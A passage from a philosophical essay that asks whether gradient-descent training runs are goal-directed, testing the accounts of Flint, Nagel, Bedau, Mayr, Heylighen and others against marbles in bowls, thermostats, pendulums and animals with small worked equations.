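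This test gives different results for a training run depending on where one draws the boundary. The data and code that determine each update are outside the parameters but inside the computer, so the parameters resemble the swimmer in the current, and the computer resembles the swimmer who wants quiet. But a marble's steering would also be internal if one drew the boundary around the marble, its bowl and the Earth. McShea and Babcock agree that "internal" means something only relative to a stated level, so they would probably rely on the number of levels to tell such a system from an animal. It is also doubtful whether the data and code form a field, since they don't surround the parameters in space.

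### The basin of the √2 program

Flint's program for finding the square root of two shows how much a basin can depend on details. Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number whatsoever. With the objective (x² − 2)² and a step size of 0.001, each pass through the program replaces the estimate x with

x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

If x is between 0 and √252, or about 15.87, the expression in brackets is positive. The next estimate is then positive and below 6.2, and later estimates move steadily to √2. Starting values between −√252 and 0 lead to −√2. If x starts at exactly 0, it stays there because the slope is zero, and the program stops with the wrong answer.

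If descent starts above 15.87, the first step crosses 0. Starting between 15.87 and about 21, it ends at −√2. Starting at 22, it crosses 0 twice and ends at √2. The ranges of starting points that lead to −√2 and √2 alternate and get narrower up to √502, or about 22.4. From any larger start, each step lands farther from 0 than the last, until the numbers are too big for the programming language to handle and the program crashes.

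So the basin is much smaller than Flint says, and its size depends on the learning rate. The first limit falls from 15.87 to about 5.2 with a step size of 0.01, and rises to about 50 with a step size of 0.0001. Convexity doesn't guarantee convergence either, although Flint writes that gradient descent is certain to reach the minimum of a convex function, one that curves upward everywhere. On the convex function x⁴, gradient descent also diverges from starting points beyond about 22.4 if the step size is 0.001.

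The program is still an optimizing system, because it reaches a tiny target from a much wider range of starts. But gradient flow would reach √2 from every positive start, and so would a ball creeping through honey in a valley with this shape. The ball is more robust than the program, as measured by the disturbances to x that each can recover from.

### Metal bars, black holes and bottle caps

In the comments below Flint's essay, one reader tested the definition on a metal bar with an uneven temperature. Heat spreads through the bar until the temperature is uniform, whatever the starting pattern, as long as the bar doesn't vaporize. In the simplest model, the temperature difference d between two halves of the bar changes at the rate −kd, for some constant k. This is gradient flow on ½kd², so the bar is as good a case as the ball. The reader added that the bar is in one way more robust than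 an AI, because losing a tiny piece of metal might disable a computer but wouldn't stop the bar from conducting heat. A ranking by robustness could therefore put the bar above the AI.

Flint could try to exclude the bar by counting the possible arrangements of its atoms. The essay uses such a count to exclude the universe as a whole, or to treat it as an extremely weak case. Nearly all arrangements of the universe's matter are close to maximum disorder, so a universe that drifts into disorder isn't moving towards a small target. The same is true of the bar, because nearly all arrangements of its atoms with a given energy have an almost uniform temperature.

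The same is true of the ball, which is a problem for this reply. When the ball stops, its energy has spread among the molecules of the valley and the air, and there are vastly more ways to arrange the energy like this than with the ball keeping it. Another reader raised the problem using the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed container. Entropy, which reflects the number of microscopic arrangements, increases as the mushroom grows, and the reader concluded that no closed physical system ever moves into a smaller set of states. Liouville's theorem, applied at the level of molecules, supports this conclusion.

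Flint's essay suggests assuming an outside power source, or looking only at a limited period of time. The time limit doesn't help with the mushroom, whose entropy rises from the start. An outside connection does help, because the system can pass its disorder to the surroundings, but Flint's definition requires a closed system, and this one no longer is. The other solution is to describe each system by a few chosen variables, such as the position of the ball or the temperature along the bar. The ball and the bar then both qualify.

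Another reader asked whether a black hole turns its galaxy into a system that optimizes for a bigger black hole. Flint replied that it does, and compared it to a ball rolling down a hill. Flint added that the definition isn't yet a good account of agency, since a black hole doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles.

A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected that Flint had excluded the bottle cap partly by choosing a basin no larger than the target. If the basin included water outside the bottle, and the cap let molecules in but not out, all the water in a sealed room would eventually collect in the bottle. Flint accepted a similar device, a container that evaporates water and condenses it in one place, as an optimizing system. This is consistent with excluding ordinary caps, which do nothing to bring back water from outside. However, a one-way cap that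 used no energy would be impossible, because it would be a version of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that sorts molecules without expending energy.

The same researcher pointed out that the satellite's status as an optimizing system depends on the chosen target. Air resistance slowly brings a real satellite down, so it behaves like a ball in a valley if the target is a pile of junk on the Earth's surface. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course is an optimizing system for staying in its orbit.

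The definition also leaves out some of what people ordinarily call optimization. A program could find the minimum of x² − 6x by taking the derivative, 2x − 6, and solving 2x − 6 = 0 to get 3. It never holds an estimate that gradually improves. One reader saw this as a serious objection, because the idea of maximizing or minimizing something doesn't involve time. Another answered that the computer still passes through a series of physical states on its way to the result. That is true, but if someone overwrote the derivative halfway through, the program would give the wrong answer. Flint's definition seems to describe a kind of settling, and optimization can happen without it. This matters little for gradient descent, which works by repeated improvement.

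Target sets are awkward for aims that have no end point. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final state to reach, and engineers often stop a training run while the loss is still falling. Several readers therefore suggested replacing the target set with a preference ordering, a ranking of states from worse to better, and looking for systems that keep moving up the ranking despite disturbances. Flint worried that every system would then count as an optimizing system, because someone could always invent a ranking to fit its behavior.

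In response, a reader described a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. The rock stays wherever one puts it, so the only ranking that fits ranks all states equally. Flint agreed that this shouldn't count, and said that a good measure would have to score such a ranking zero. Systems that cycle, such as the thermostat, are also exceptions. But Flint's worry is justified for systems that settle, because nearly all of them have a suitable ranking by Conley's theorem.

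### Putting a number on the degree

The claim that the ball has a lower degree of optimization than an animal requires a way to compare them. A natural measure is the size of the target divided by the size of the basin, expressed in bits. A target that fills half the basin scores one bit, and a target that fills a quarter scores two. Flint's program stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸, which happens within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of √2. Compared with the range from 0 to 15.87, this target scores about 34 bits. If the program stopped a thousand times farther from √2, it would score about ten bits less, although its estimates would follow the same path up to that point.

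The score also depends on how one describes the states. Suppose a system takes every value of x between 0 and 1 to somewhere between 0 and 0.01. The target is a hundredth of the basin, so the score is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If one describes the same system by the variable u = x^0.1, the basin still runs from 0 to 1, but the target runs from 0 to 0.01^0.1, or about 0.63, and the score is only 0.66 bits. With u = x², the score is 13.3 bits. By changing the exponent, one can give this system any positive score without changing what it does.

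One of Flint's readers found a related problem. If dummy variables that all go to zero after every step are added to a system's description, the basin can be made as large as one likes while the target stays the same size. Flint might answer that configurations have to be physical, but that would exclude only imaginary variables. A programmer could add a thousand real one-bit memory cells to a computer, with an instruction to set them to zero on every pass, and the score would rise by a thousand bits. The reader suggested choosing the simplest description of each system, but expected the result to depend on the observer's assumptions about what is simple.

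Yudkowsky's idea of comparing a result with what would arise spontaneously offers a partial solution, because probabilities don't depend on the choice of variable. If a random start has a 1 percent chance of already being in the target, the score is 6.6 bits whether one records x or u. But one still has to choose the probabilities. For a training run, a reasonable choice is the known distribution from which engineers usually draw the initial parameters at random. However, if a machine released balls into honey from positions drawn from that same distribution, in a valley shaped like the loss, the balls would score as well as gradient flow. So this measure doesn't give the ball a lower degree of goal-directedness than the training run it imitates.

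### A ball with a switch

Retargetability looks more promising, because the √2 program has it and a ball in an ordinary valley doesn't. In the line of code that calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), changing the subtracted 2 to a 3, a difference of one bit in binary, sends the estimate to √3. The line that calculates the objective can stay as it is, because nothing in the program uses its result. After the change, as the estimate moves from 1 to √3, the old objective falls from 1 to 0 at √2 and then rises back to 1.

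Suppose a ball rolls down a track that forks, with a bowl at the end of each branch. A switch at the fork determines which branch the ball takes, and a motor sets the switch according to the contents of one memory cell. Changing that cell sends the ball to the other bowl. The change is microscopic and the track works as well as before, so the system is retargetable in Flint's sense. With ten rows of forks and one memory cell for each row, the ball could be sent to any of 1,024 bowls.

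Flint's definition applies to whole systems, and both the ball with its switches and Flint's program contain a small part that determines where another part ends up. The switches were added to the ball's surroundings and don't change the ball itself. Likewise, the estimate in Flint's program doesn't contain its target, which depends on the surrounding code.

The track is still less robust than a robot whose job is to put the ball in a particular bowl. If someone moves the ball to the wrong bowl, the robot can carry it to the right one, but on the track it stays where it is. The √2 program is like the track, because an estimate moved to the wrong side of 0 settles at −√2. A thermostat is more robust, since it brings the room back from any temperature the heating can cope with, and turning its dial retargets it. One of Flint's readers noted that tampering with its temperature sensor also retargets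 it, while tampering with the heater usually doesn't.

Flint says that a tree is hard to retarget because its DNA is in every cell. The ball with ten switches is therefore more retargetable than a tree, but hardly anyone would say it is closer to having a goal. Retargetability measures how easily someone else can redirect a system, and a system can be easy to redirect without having any aim of its own.

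## The view that goal-directed systems are flexible and persistent

How a system responds to obstacles is a more natural sign of a goal than retargetability. A falcon chasing a pigeon turns when the pigeon turns, and it can begin the chase from any corner of a field. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosophers Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel argued that goal-directedness consists in such behavior.

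Their account rests on plasticity and persistence, the two signs that McShea later adopted. The falcon is plastic because it can start from anywhere, and persistent because it adjusts to the pigeon's movements. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines plasticity so that it also covers reaching an outcome by different causal routes, and requires persistence only for disturbances within some range. Neither definition involves purposes or intentions, which was much of their appeal. Anyone could test for a goal by disturbing a system and watching where it ended up, without knowing how it worked inside. The same test would apply to a kidney, a homing missile and a cat.

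The test does exclude some things. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Nagel denied that the knee-jerk reflex is goal-directed, because it lacks persistence. If someone holds the leg down, the reflex doesn't produce another movement that gets the foot to the same place.

### Water in the blood and a marble in honey

Nagel's best-known biological example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays close to 90 percent. *Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau 1992) describes a simplified version in which the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks, the kidneys take out more and the muscles release less. When it sweats, both adjust the other way.

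Tugby's book *Teleology* sets out Nagel's general definition of a "directively organized" system. Some changes to one part of a system would take it out of its goal state if the other parts stayed the same. Nagel calls these changes primary variations. The system is directively organized towards the goal state if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change in a way that brings the system back to that state. The wider the range, the more directively organized the system is.

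A small model makes the comparison with a marble exact. Let u be the number of percentage points by which the water content exceeds 90. For small disturbances, we can write

u′ = −au − bu + d

where a is the strength of the kidneys' response, b is the strength of the muscles' response, and d is the water that the animal gains or loses by drinking and sweating. A marble creeping through honey in a parabolic bowl obeys

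x′ = −cx + d

where x is its distance from the middle, c depends on the bowl and the honey, and d is any push from outside. If c equals a + b, the two equations are the same. The marble reaches the bottom from either side, so it is plastic, and it rolls back after a push, so it is persistent. It even recovers at the same rate as the blood.

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) gives a general reason for this by deriving plasticity and persistence from attractors. A system with a wide basin of attraction can reach its attractor from many starting points, and it returns there after any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. Because the same reasoning applies to the marble, Heylighen counts only attractors that are far from equilibrium as goals.

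Nagel admitted that plasticity and persistence are present in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored", and he feared that this would make the concept of goal-directedness superfluous. Two founders of cybernetics, Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, seem to have been content to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed.

Bedau has another reason for not simply accepting that the marble has a goal. If plasticity and persistence are enough for having a goal, a malfunctioning system's goal is whatever it pursues. A thermostat with a faulty sensor might hold a room at 30 degrees when someone has set it to 20. Most people would say that it is failing to keep the room at 20, but its behavior is plastic and persistent only with respect to 30.

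### Six conditions that might exclude the marble

Bedau calls the task of excluding marbles and pendulums the equilibrium problem. Nagel's solution was to require "orthogonal" variables, meaning that, within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Sommerhoff had a similar requirement. For example, no law of nature prevents a chicken from always pecking to the left of a grain, so if it hits the grain wherever the grain lies, its accuracy needs explaining. But the laws of motion determine which way a marble displaced to the left will roll.

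Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. Perhaps any two will do, as long as they affect the system's behavior. Bedau agrees that this would exclude an ordinary marble or pendulum, but it would admit a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature, and a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, where gravity weakens as the balloon rises. These counterexamples succeed, since gravity ten kilometers up is only about 0.3 percent weaker than at sea level, and such a small change can hardly give a pendulum a goal. The condition may not exclude even the ordinary marble. A marble can pass through any point at any of a range of speeds, so its position and velocity are independent in Nagel's sense.

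A defender could reply that temperature and altitude only complicate the pendulum's motion, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both help to restore the water content. Perhaps, then, a goal-directed system needs two independent restoring forces. Bedau answers with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and the magnet both pull the bob towards its lowest point, and neither depends on the other. For small swings with heavy friction, the pendulum's equation is

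x′ = −ax − bx + d

with a for gravity and b for the magnet. This is the model of the blood again. Anyone who thinks that a second restoring force is what gives the blood system a goal would have to give the magnetic pendulum one too.

Requiring the parts of a goal-directed system to coordinate might exclude gravity and magnetism, whose effects simply add together. Bedau points out that this would also exclude the blood system in Nagel's example, where the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water in the blood and not to each other. He is right about the example, but a real mammal is better coordinated. Its brain senses how concentrated the blood is, releases a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, and makes the animal thirsty.

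Even if we required coordination, some pendulums would still qualify as goal-directed. Suppose we put two electromagnets under a pendulum and split a constant current between them, so that when less flows through one, more flows through the other. Each magnet now compensates when the other weakens, but it would be strange if this wiring had given the pendulum a goal.

Nagel also suggested that whatever deflects a system must be independent of whatever restores it. Bedau objects that this would exclude most goal-directed systems, because persistence is the matching of restoring forces to deflecting ones. Whether the objection holds depends on which variable counts as deflecting. In the marble's equation, the outside push d can have any value wherever the marble is, so if d is the deflecting variable, it is independent of the restoring term −cx and the marble meets the condition. If the deflecting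 variable is the displacement x, it determines the restoring term and the marble does not meet the condition. The blood system gives the same two results, since an animal can drink at any time but the water content of its blood determines how its kidneys respond, so the condition does not distinguish it from the marble on either reading.

After the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticized this condition, Nagel revised it to require that deflecting and restoring variables be independent except for any connection the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. The connection therefore comes from the machine's construction, not from a law of nature.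 Nagel thought this distinguished the governor from a pendulum.

Bedau replies that someone could also shatter the bowl or slice off its sides, and the marble would no longer roll back. The comparison with a disconnected governor isn't perfect, because the governor can still have any spread, while the sideways force on a marble on a flat floor is always zero. But if we replace the bowl with a board that someone tilts at will, the marble can be at any position on any slope, so the connection between position and slope must have come from the bowl's shape. Bedau's counterexample therefore works with this small change. Nagel's condition does better with a rock in free fall, because only breaking up the Earth would break the link between the rock's position and the pull on it.

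The condition also depends on what scientists know. Suppes notes that Nagel required independence only relative to known laws of nature, and regarded this as an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel had earlier observed that people once thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and changed their minds as physics improved. He left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. If it depends on known laws, a discovery could make a system stop having a goal even though the system itself had not changed.

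The last condition is that the causal connection between deflection and restoration must not be simple and direct. Bedau attributes this idea to the philosopher Robert Van Gulick and agrees that it excludes the marble and includes the blood system, a guided missile and a woodpecker looking for grubs. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum in a gravity-free chamber. Its steel bob hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet, and the whole device hangs from another pendulum. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature, which determines the length of the band.

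This contraption doesn't quite refute the condition, because its complications affect the magnet's strength and the band's length, while the magnet still pulls the bob back directly once it moves off center. A better counterexample is a marble connected to a spring through fifty gears and levers, so that moving the marble stretches the spring, which then pulls the marble back. The connection is long and indirect, but the marble has no more of a goal than if it were attached directly to the spring. If a sensor and a motor replaced the gears, the device would resemble a thermostat and might count as having a goal, but that would be because of the sensing, not the length of the chain.

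Bedau concludes that adding complexity to a pendulum never makes it goal-directed, and suggests that it lacks a benefit to someone or something. The six failures show that independence and indirectness are too easy to build into a pendulum, though they do not prove that every condition of this type must fail.

### The same conditions applied to gradient descent

In a training run, the restoring part of each update is the step down the true slope of the loss. Several things can deflect the parameters, such as a batch of examples whose slope differs from that of the full data set, or a programmer who overwrites a value. For the loss L(x) = x² with a learning rate of 0.1, an error e in the slope changes the update to

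x ← x − 0.1(2x + e)

so −0.2x is the restoring part and −0.1e is the deflecting part. If e were always 1, x would settle at −0.5, where the two parts are 0.1 and −0.1 and cancel out. For the same reason, a marble in a steady wind comes to rest a little way up the side of its bowl.

Whether the two parts are independent depends on the run. In this example, e can have any value at any x, but in a real network the errors usually depend on the parameters. For instance, if a network fits every training example perfectly, the slope is typically zero for every batch, so there is no error left. The restoring part always depends on the parameters, just as the pull on the marble depends on its position. Requiring deflection to be independent of restoration is therefore as ambiguous for a training run as for a marble.

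A training run easily satisfies most of the other conditions. Its parameters can take any combination of values, so it has as many independent variables as the network has parameters. It also has many restoring forces, because each training example exerts its own pull on the parameters, and an engineer can change one example without altering the pull of the others. A program links the parameters to the update, much as a machine links the engine to the governor. If a programmer replaced the calculated slope with arbitrary numbers, any update could occur with any parameters. But simple physical systems can meet these conditions too. A marble in a round bowl has two independent coordinates, a magnetic pendulum has two restoring forces, and breaking the bowl would remove the link between the marble's position and the force that returns it to the center.

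Coordination is harder to judge. With the loss (ab − 1)², the slope with respect to a is 2b(ab − 1), so the update to a depends on the current value of b. The updates are coordinated in this loose sense, but so is the motion of a marble on a surface of the same shape, because the force on the marble in one direction depends on its position in the other.

Only the requirement of an indirect connection clearly separates an ordinary training run from an ordinary marble. After someone overwrites a parameter, the computer has to run examples through the network, compare the outputs with the desired ones, and work back through the layers to find the slopes before correcting the change. The marble responds directly to the slope underneath it. But the marble with fifty gears also has an indirect connection, so this difference is not good evidence that the run has a goal.

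### Goals that are never reached

The account also excludes some systems that it should include. If having a goal means reaching an outcome flexibly, a system that never reaches the outcome doesn't have that goal. Yet a missile that misses because of a decoy still has a goal, and so does a cat that waits all night at an empty mousehole. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used the cat to show that behavior may not even reveal which goal an animal has. If no mouse appears, the cat's crouching fits both waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird.

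Training runs fail too. With a learning rate of 1.1, the run on x² overshoots the minimum by more at every step. The run is neither plastic nor persistent with respect to a low loss, so on this account a low loss was never its goal, even though an engineer might say that it tried to minimize the loss and failed.

A goal might instead be defined by what a system would do in other circumstances, so that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if, had one appeared, the cat would have adjusted to its movements and caught it. Tugby argues that this has the same problem as defining dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen. On the simplest definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a wire is live if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, the "electro-fink", that cuts the power at the instant of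 contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, but no current would ever flow. Similarly, the cat could be waiting for a mouse but not catch one that appeared, because its owner would immediately offer it salmon.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to fix the definition of dispositions by adding that the object must keep the relevant internal properties for long enough. For the cat, the question would then be what it would do if its state of mind stayed the same. This handles the salmon case, but not cases of outside interference. Boron rods prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without removing the uranium's disposition to react, and strange shadows could make a hawk miss its prey without changing its goal.

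The expected behavior can also occur without the disposition. Lewis described a sturdy styrofoam dish that would break if struck, but only because someone who hates the noise it makes would come and tear it apart. Similarly, Scheffler's cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't crouching for cream.

Woodfield considered adding the condition that no obstacles are present. But a list of every possible obstacle would never end, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition becomes the trivial claim that the cat would catch a mouse unless something stopped it. Requiring that the cat's goal not change would exclude the salmon without a list, but it would use the concept of a goal to define a goal. Tugby leaves open whether a satisfactory definition is possible, but argues that the long, unfinished debate about dispositions gives little reason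 to expect one.

Some of this is easier for gradient descent, because the update rule determines what a run will do after any disturbance. In simple cases, one can therefore identify the obstacles without mentioning goals. For the √2 program, one can calculate which replacement values will lead back to √2.

The definition also needs to say which changes of circumstances are relevant. The run that diverged would have reached the minimum with a smaller learning rate. Similarly, a marble that rolls off an upturned bowl would have rolled to the middle if someone had turned the bowl the right way up. If the run has a goal for this reason, it is hard to see why the marble doesn't. A training run would also lower a different loss if someone supplied different data, just as the cat would chase cream if it were offered some.

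Allowing for failure also makes the equilibrium problem worse. A marble glued anywhere on the side of a bowl would roll to the bottom if the glue gave way. A definition loose enough to include the waiting cat seems to include the glued marble too.

Tugby reverses the explanation. On this view, the cat would chase a mouse because it has that goal, and the goal is a real property of the cat, perhaps a "power", as some philosophers take fragility to be. A power is directed at its effect even if the effect never occurs, so a system can have a goal it never achieves. This does little to exclude the marble, however, because Tugby describes goal-directed powers as flexible and persistent, and accepts that most or even all powers might qualify if the threshold for flexibility and persistence is low. The theory also provides no way to find out whether a training run has the relevant power, apart from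 examining the same behavior as before.

### Parts that work together

The philosopher Michael Trestman kept to a purely causal approach and proposed "coherent dynamical convergence" as the criterion for goal-directedness. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) explains that under a criterion of this kind, a system must arrive at the same result in a variety of circumstances, and its different parts must work together. The paper contrasts a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind.

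The marble passes the first part. It fails the second if the system is the marble alone, because a uniform ball has no parts with different jobs. But if the system includes the bowl, one could say that the bowl and gravity together bring the marble to the bottom. A natural objection is that the bowl and gravity don't really work together, but the same is true of the kidneys and muscles in Nagel's simplified example.

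A stricter reading would require the result to support the system's other processes. A cat's hunting feeds the muscles it hunts with, whereas a marble's reaching the bottom supports no other process in the marble. This would exclude the marble and the magnetic pendulum, but it would probably also exclude a thermostat, which works just as well in a cold room, and a training run, since a low loss doesn't keep the computer going. So the criterion either has trouble with marbles in complicated surroundings or excludes the training run too. As well as appealing to coherence to exclude a ball at the bottom of a pit, Busseniers and colleagues describe it as a natural equilibrium, unlike a goal that takes continuing energy to maintain.

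One could instead stop trying to exclude the ball and rank systems by the complexity of their attractor landscapes, as *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* considers doing. This would put the ball on the same scale as the creatures of Lenia, a computer simulation of lifelike patterns. Even if the ranking is useful for comparing creatures, a training run would rank no higher than the ball in honey that has the same attractors and basins.

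In addition to compensation for disturbances, Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* requires that an action begin in relation to a goal and end in a way that makes sense given that goal, for example because the system registers success or gives up. This requirement supports counting the cat as goal-directed, since it may eventually leave the mousehole, and counts against the marble, which stops only because friction has used up its energy.

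The program for finding √2 is a closer case, because it stops when the slope is nearly zero. But stopping isn't the same as registering success, since the program also stops if it starts at 0. A programmer could make it check whether x² is close to 2 before stopping, but if it started at 0, it would then stay there forever unless the programmer also told it to start somewhere else or give up.

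## The view that a goal-seeker needs its own energy supply, feedback or information

When someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl, the marble rolls back using the energy of the push. A falcon chasing a pigeon uses energy from food, and it turns because it has seen the pigeon turn. So a marble and an animal might recover from disturbances in the same way and still differ in what powers and guides them. A training run and a ball moving through honey could also differ in this way, even though both obey the same equation.

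### Energy from inside

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. It classifies behavior as active when the object supplies the energy for its own response, and passive when all the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone. On this scheme, only active behavior can be purposeful, but some active behavior has no purpose. A clock drives its own hands, but not towards any particular final state, whereas a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose built into it.

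The marble seems passive. But the definition allows an object to store energy from an earlier input, as a boulder on a hilltop arguably does. A child's nudge can start the boulder rolling, but nearly all the energy of the crash comes from its height. The behavior is active if the object is the boulder and the Earth together, but passive if the object is the boulder alone, because gravity then acts on it from outside.

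Rosenblueth and colleagues also class a bird's soaring as passive, because the bird controls energy that remains outside it. Yet a vulture that circles on rising air while it looks for a carcass is surely pursuing something, so control of the energy matters and its source does not. The vulture does use some of its own energy to tilt its wings, but much less than the rising air supplies to keep it up, and this energy matters only because it steers the bird.

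Whether a training run is active or passive again depends on what one counts as the object. The parameters alone are passive, because the processor changes them. A laptop that runs the √2 program on its battery is active. If someone plugs it in, it becomes passive on a literal reading of the definition, because its energy now comes directly from the wall outlet. The update rule, taken as mathematics, has no power source, so the distinction doesn't apply to it.

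In *Changing ideologies*, a 1997 interview, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr makes a related distinction based on what brings a process to its end. He calls a process "teleomatic" if universal laws alone determine where it ends, as when a stone falls to the floor or a red-hot piece of iron cools to room temperature. "Teleonomic" processes get their direction from a program, which in organisms is genetic. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) distinguishes an endpoint from a goal. A rainstorm has an endpoint, when the rain stops, but no goal.

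*Teleological and Teleonomic* (MacNeill, 2006) summarizes an earlier essay in which Mayr counts the programmed behavior of machines as teleonomic too. A training run then qualifies, since a program controls every update. Evolution by natural selection, which people often compare with training, does not qualify, because Mayr held that it produces programs without following one.

The trouble is that a program can also imitate a rock. Suppose a programmer wants to simulate a marble creeping through honey in a parabolic bowl. The simplest method is to repeat

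x ← x − 0.2x

which is also gradient descent on x² with a learning rate of 0.1. The simulated marble reaches the bottom because of a program, and the real one because of physical law. By Mayr's criterion, the simulation would be goal-directed and the marble would not, although the simulation only copies what the marble does.

Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, gives a reason to doubt that the criterion defines goal-directedness. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh had used "teleonomic" to describe systems as directed towards an end, without saying why they are. Mayr made an explanation, the program, part of the term's meaning. Hennig prefers to keep description and explanation separate, so that biologists can recognize a process as end-directed before they know its cause, and need not redescribe it if their explanation turns out to be wrong. On this view, a program may explain how something pursues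 a goal, but finding a program doesn't settle whether it has a goal.

### Far from equilibrium

Heylighen's condition comes closer to excluding marbles on physical grounds. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, which he wrote with Cliff Joslyn, contrasts a stable system, which returns to equilibrium without doing any work, with a goal-directed one, which has to intervene to reach its goal and stay there because the goal would not otherwise be an equilibrium. A rough test is to cut off the energy supply and see whether the end state lasts. A marble stays at the bottom of its bowl, but a heated room in winter cools to the outside temperature, and a cat without food dies.

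Some systems meet this condition even though hardly anyone thinks they have goals. A candle flame needs a steady supply of wax and oxygen. It takes the same shape whether it is lit with a match or a lighter, and it straightens up after a light draft bends it. A hurricane draws energy from warm seawater and can become circular again after a disturbance, but it weakens over land. Heylighen might accept these as very simple cases, since he looks for the first goal-directed systems among networks of chemical reactions.

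A table-tennis ball floating above a hair dryer passes the test, because it returns to the middle of the air stream after a light push and falls when someone turns off the dryer. It is harder to accept as a goal-seeker, because it differs from a marble in a bowl only in that its surroundings need electricity. The ball itself does no more to get back to the middle than the marble does.

A stricter condition could require a goal-seeker to maintain itself as well as have a flow of energy. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas observe that self-organizing processes tend to undermine themselves, as a flame does by using up its wax. They look for the basis of teleology in linked processes that restrain this tendency in each other. A training run does nothing to maintain itself, so it would not meet this condition.

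Heylighen's condition may also exclude too much. Lenia is a simulated world of lifelike patterns on a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At each step, a fixed growth rule raises or lowers each cell's value based on a weighted average of its neighborhood. Some patterns travel across the grid, keep their shape, and turn away from regions that the researchers have blanked out. No variable in Lenia stands for energy, so *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* objects that the condition rules these patterns out, however rich their behavior.

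Heylighen could point out that the computer running Lenia uses energy. But then every running program would meet the energy requirement, including one that simulates a marble. If only energy inside the simulated world counts, a program without an energy variable can't meet the requirement, even if it simulates an animal in every other detail.

The same choice arises for gradient descent. Mathematically, gradient flow is a standard example of settling to equilibrium. On a computer, updating the parameters takes power, and so does recovering after someone overwrites one. Keeping the result takes power if it is stored in ordinary working memory, but not if it is saved to disk. Parameters on a disk stay at a low loss much as a marble stays at the bottom of a bowl. It would be strange if saving the parameters to disk changed whether the training run had a goal.

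### A heated room and a stiff spring

Negative feedback seems more relevant to steering than an energy supply. Rosenblueth and colleagues define it as control by the error between an object's present state and its goal, with signals that restrain any movement that would overshoot. They suggest that all purposeful behavior requires it, but they also describe a snake's strike as purposeful, even though it is too fast for the snake to correct partway. They may be counting the signals the snake uses to aim before it strikes, since they require only that signals from the goal arrive "at some time".

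Suppose that a room loses heat to the outside at a rate equal to the temperature difference, and that a thermostat set to 20 degrees supplies heat at nine times the shortfall. If T is the room's temperature and E is the temperature outside, then

T′ = (E − T) + 9(20 − T)

The room settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside, and at 19 when it is 10 degrees outside. A 10-degree change outside therefore moves the room by only 1 degree. Without the heater, it would move the room by 10. The thermostat has a gain of 9, meaning each degree of error produces nine degrees of correction.

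Now consider a block in thick oil that a soft spring holds in place. A force of 10 units stretches a spring of stiffness 1 by 10 units. With a second spring of stiffness 9 beside it, the same force moves the block by only 1. If x is the displacement and d is the force, then

x′ = −x − 9x + d

This equation also describes the room if x is the change in its temperature and d is the change in the temperature outside. The room and the block resist disturbances equally well and recover at the same rate.

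Even the first term in the room's equation looks like feedback. A room without a heater loses heat faster the warmer it is, which brings it to the outside temperature. Mayr's red-hot iron cools in the same way, so it has negative feedback if that just means that a change produces an opposing response.

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that both defenders and critics of Rosenblueth and colleagues largely accepted the concept "on more or less intuitive grounds". This is a problem because we can correctly describe a spring as a loop in which displacement produces a force that reduces the displacement. The mathematics doesn't show that it is wrong to call this loop feedback, because terms such as equilibrium, gain and coupling don't obviously belong to any particular kind of object, as Thalos (2009) notes in *Systems*.

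The thermostat and the spring still differ in ways the equation leaves out. The heater burns fuel for as long as it is cold outside, while a spring can hold a block in place indefinitely without using any. The thermostat also has a separate path for its signal. Someone could cut the wire from the sensor and leave the heater working, or reverse the signal so that the heater warmed the room more the hotter the room got. A very weak current in the wire controls a large flow of heat. The spring has no separate signal for how far it is stretched, because the stretched metal itself pulls the block back.

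This is a better basis for the condition than the algebra. By this standard, the thermostat and the homing torpedo have feedback, while the spring, the cooling iron and the marble do not.

An ordinary training run has such a path, because the computer stores the slopes before using them to change the parameters. A programmer could reverse the sign of the stored slopes, and the loss would rise. However, the computer measures errors in the network's outputs, not the distance from the current parameters to the best ones. If feedback requires an error relative to a goal, the feedback in training fits the goal of producing the desired outputs better than the goal of reaching particular parameter values.

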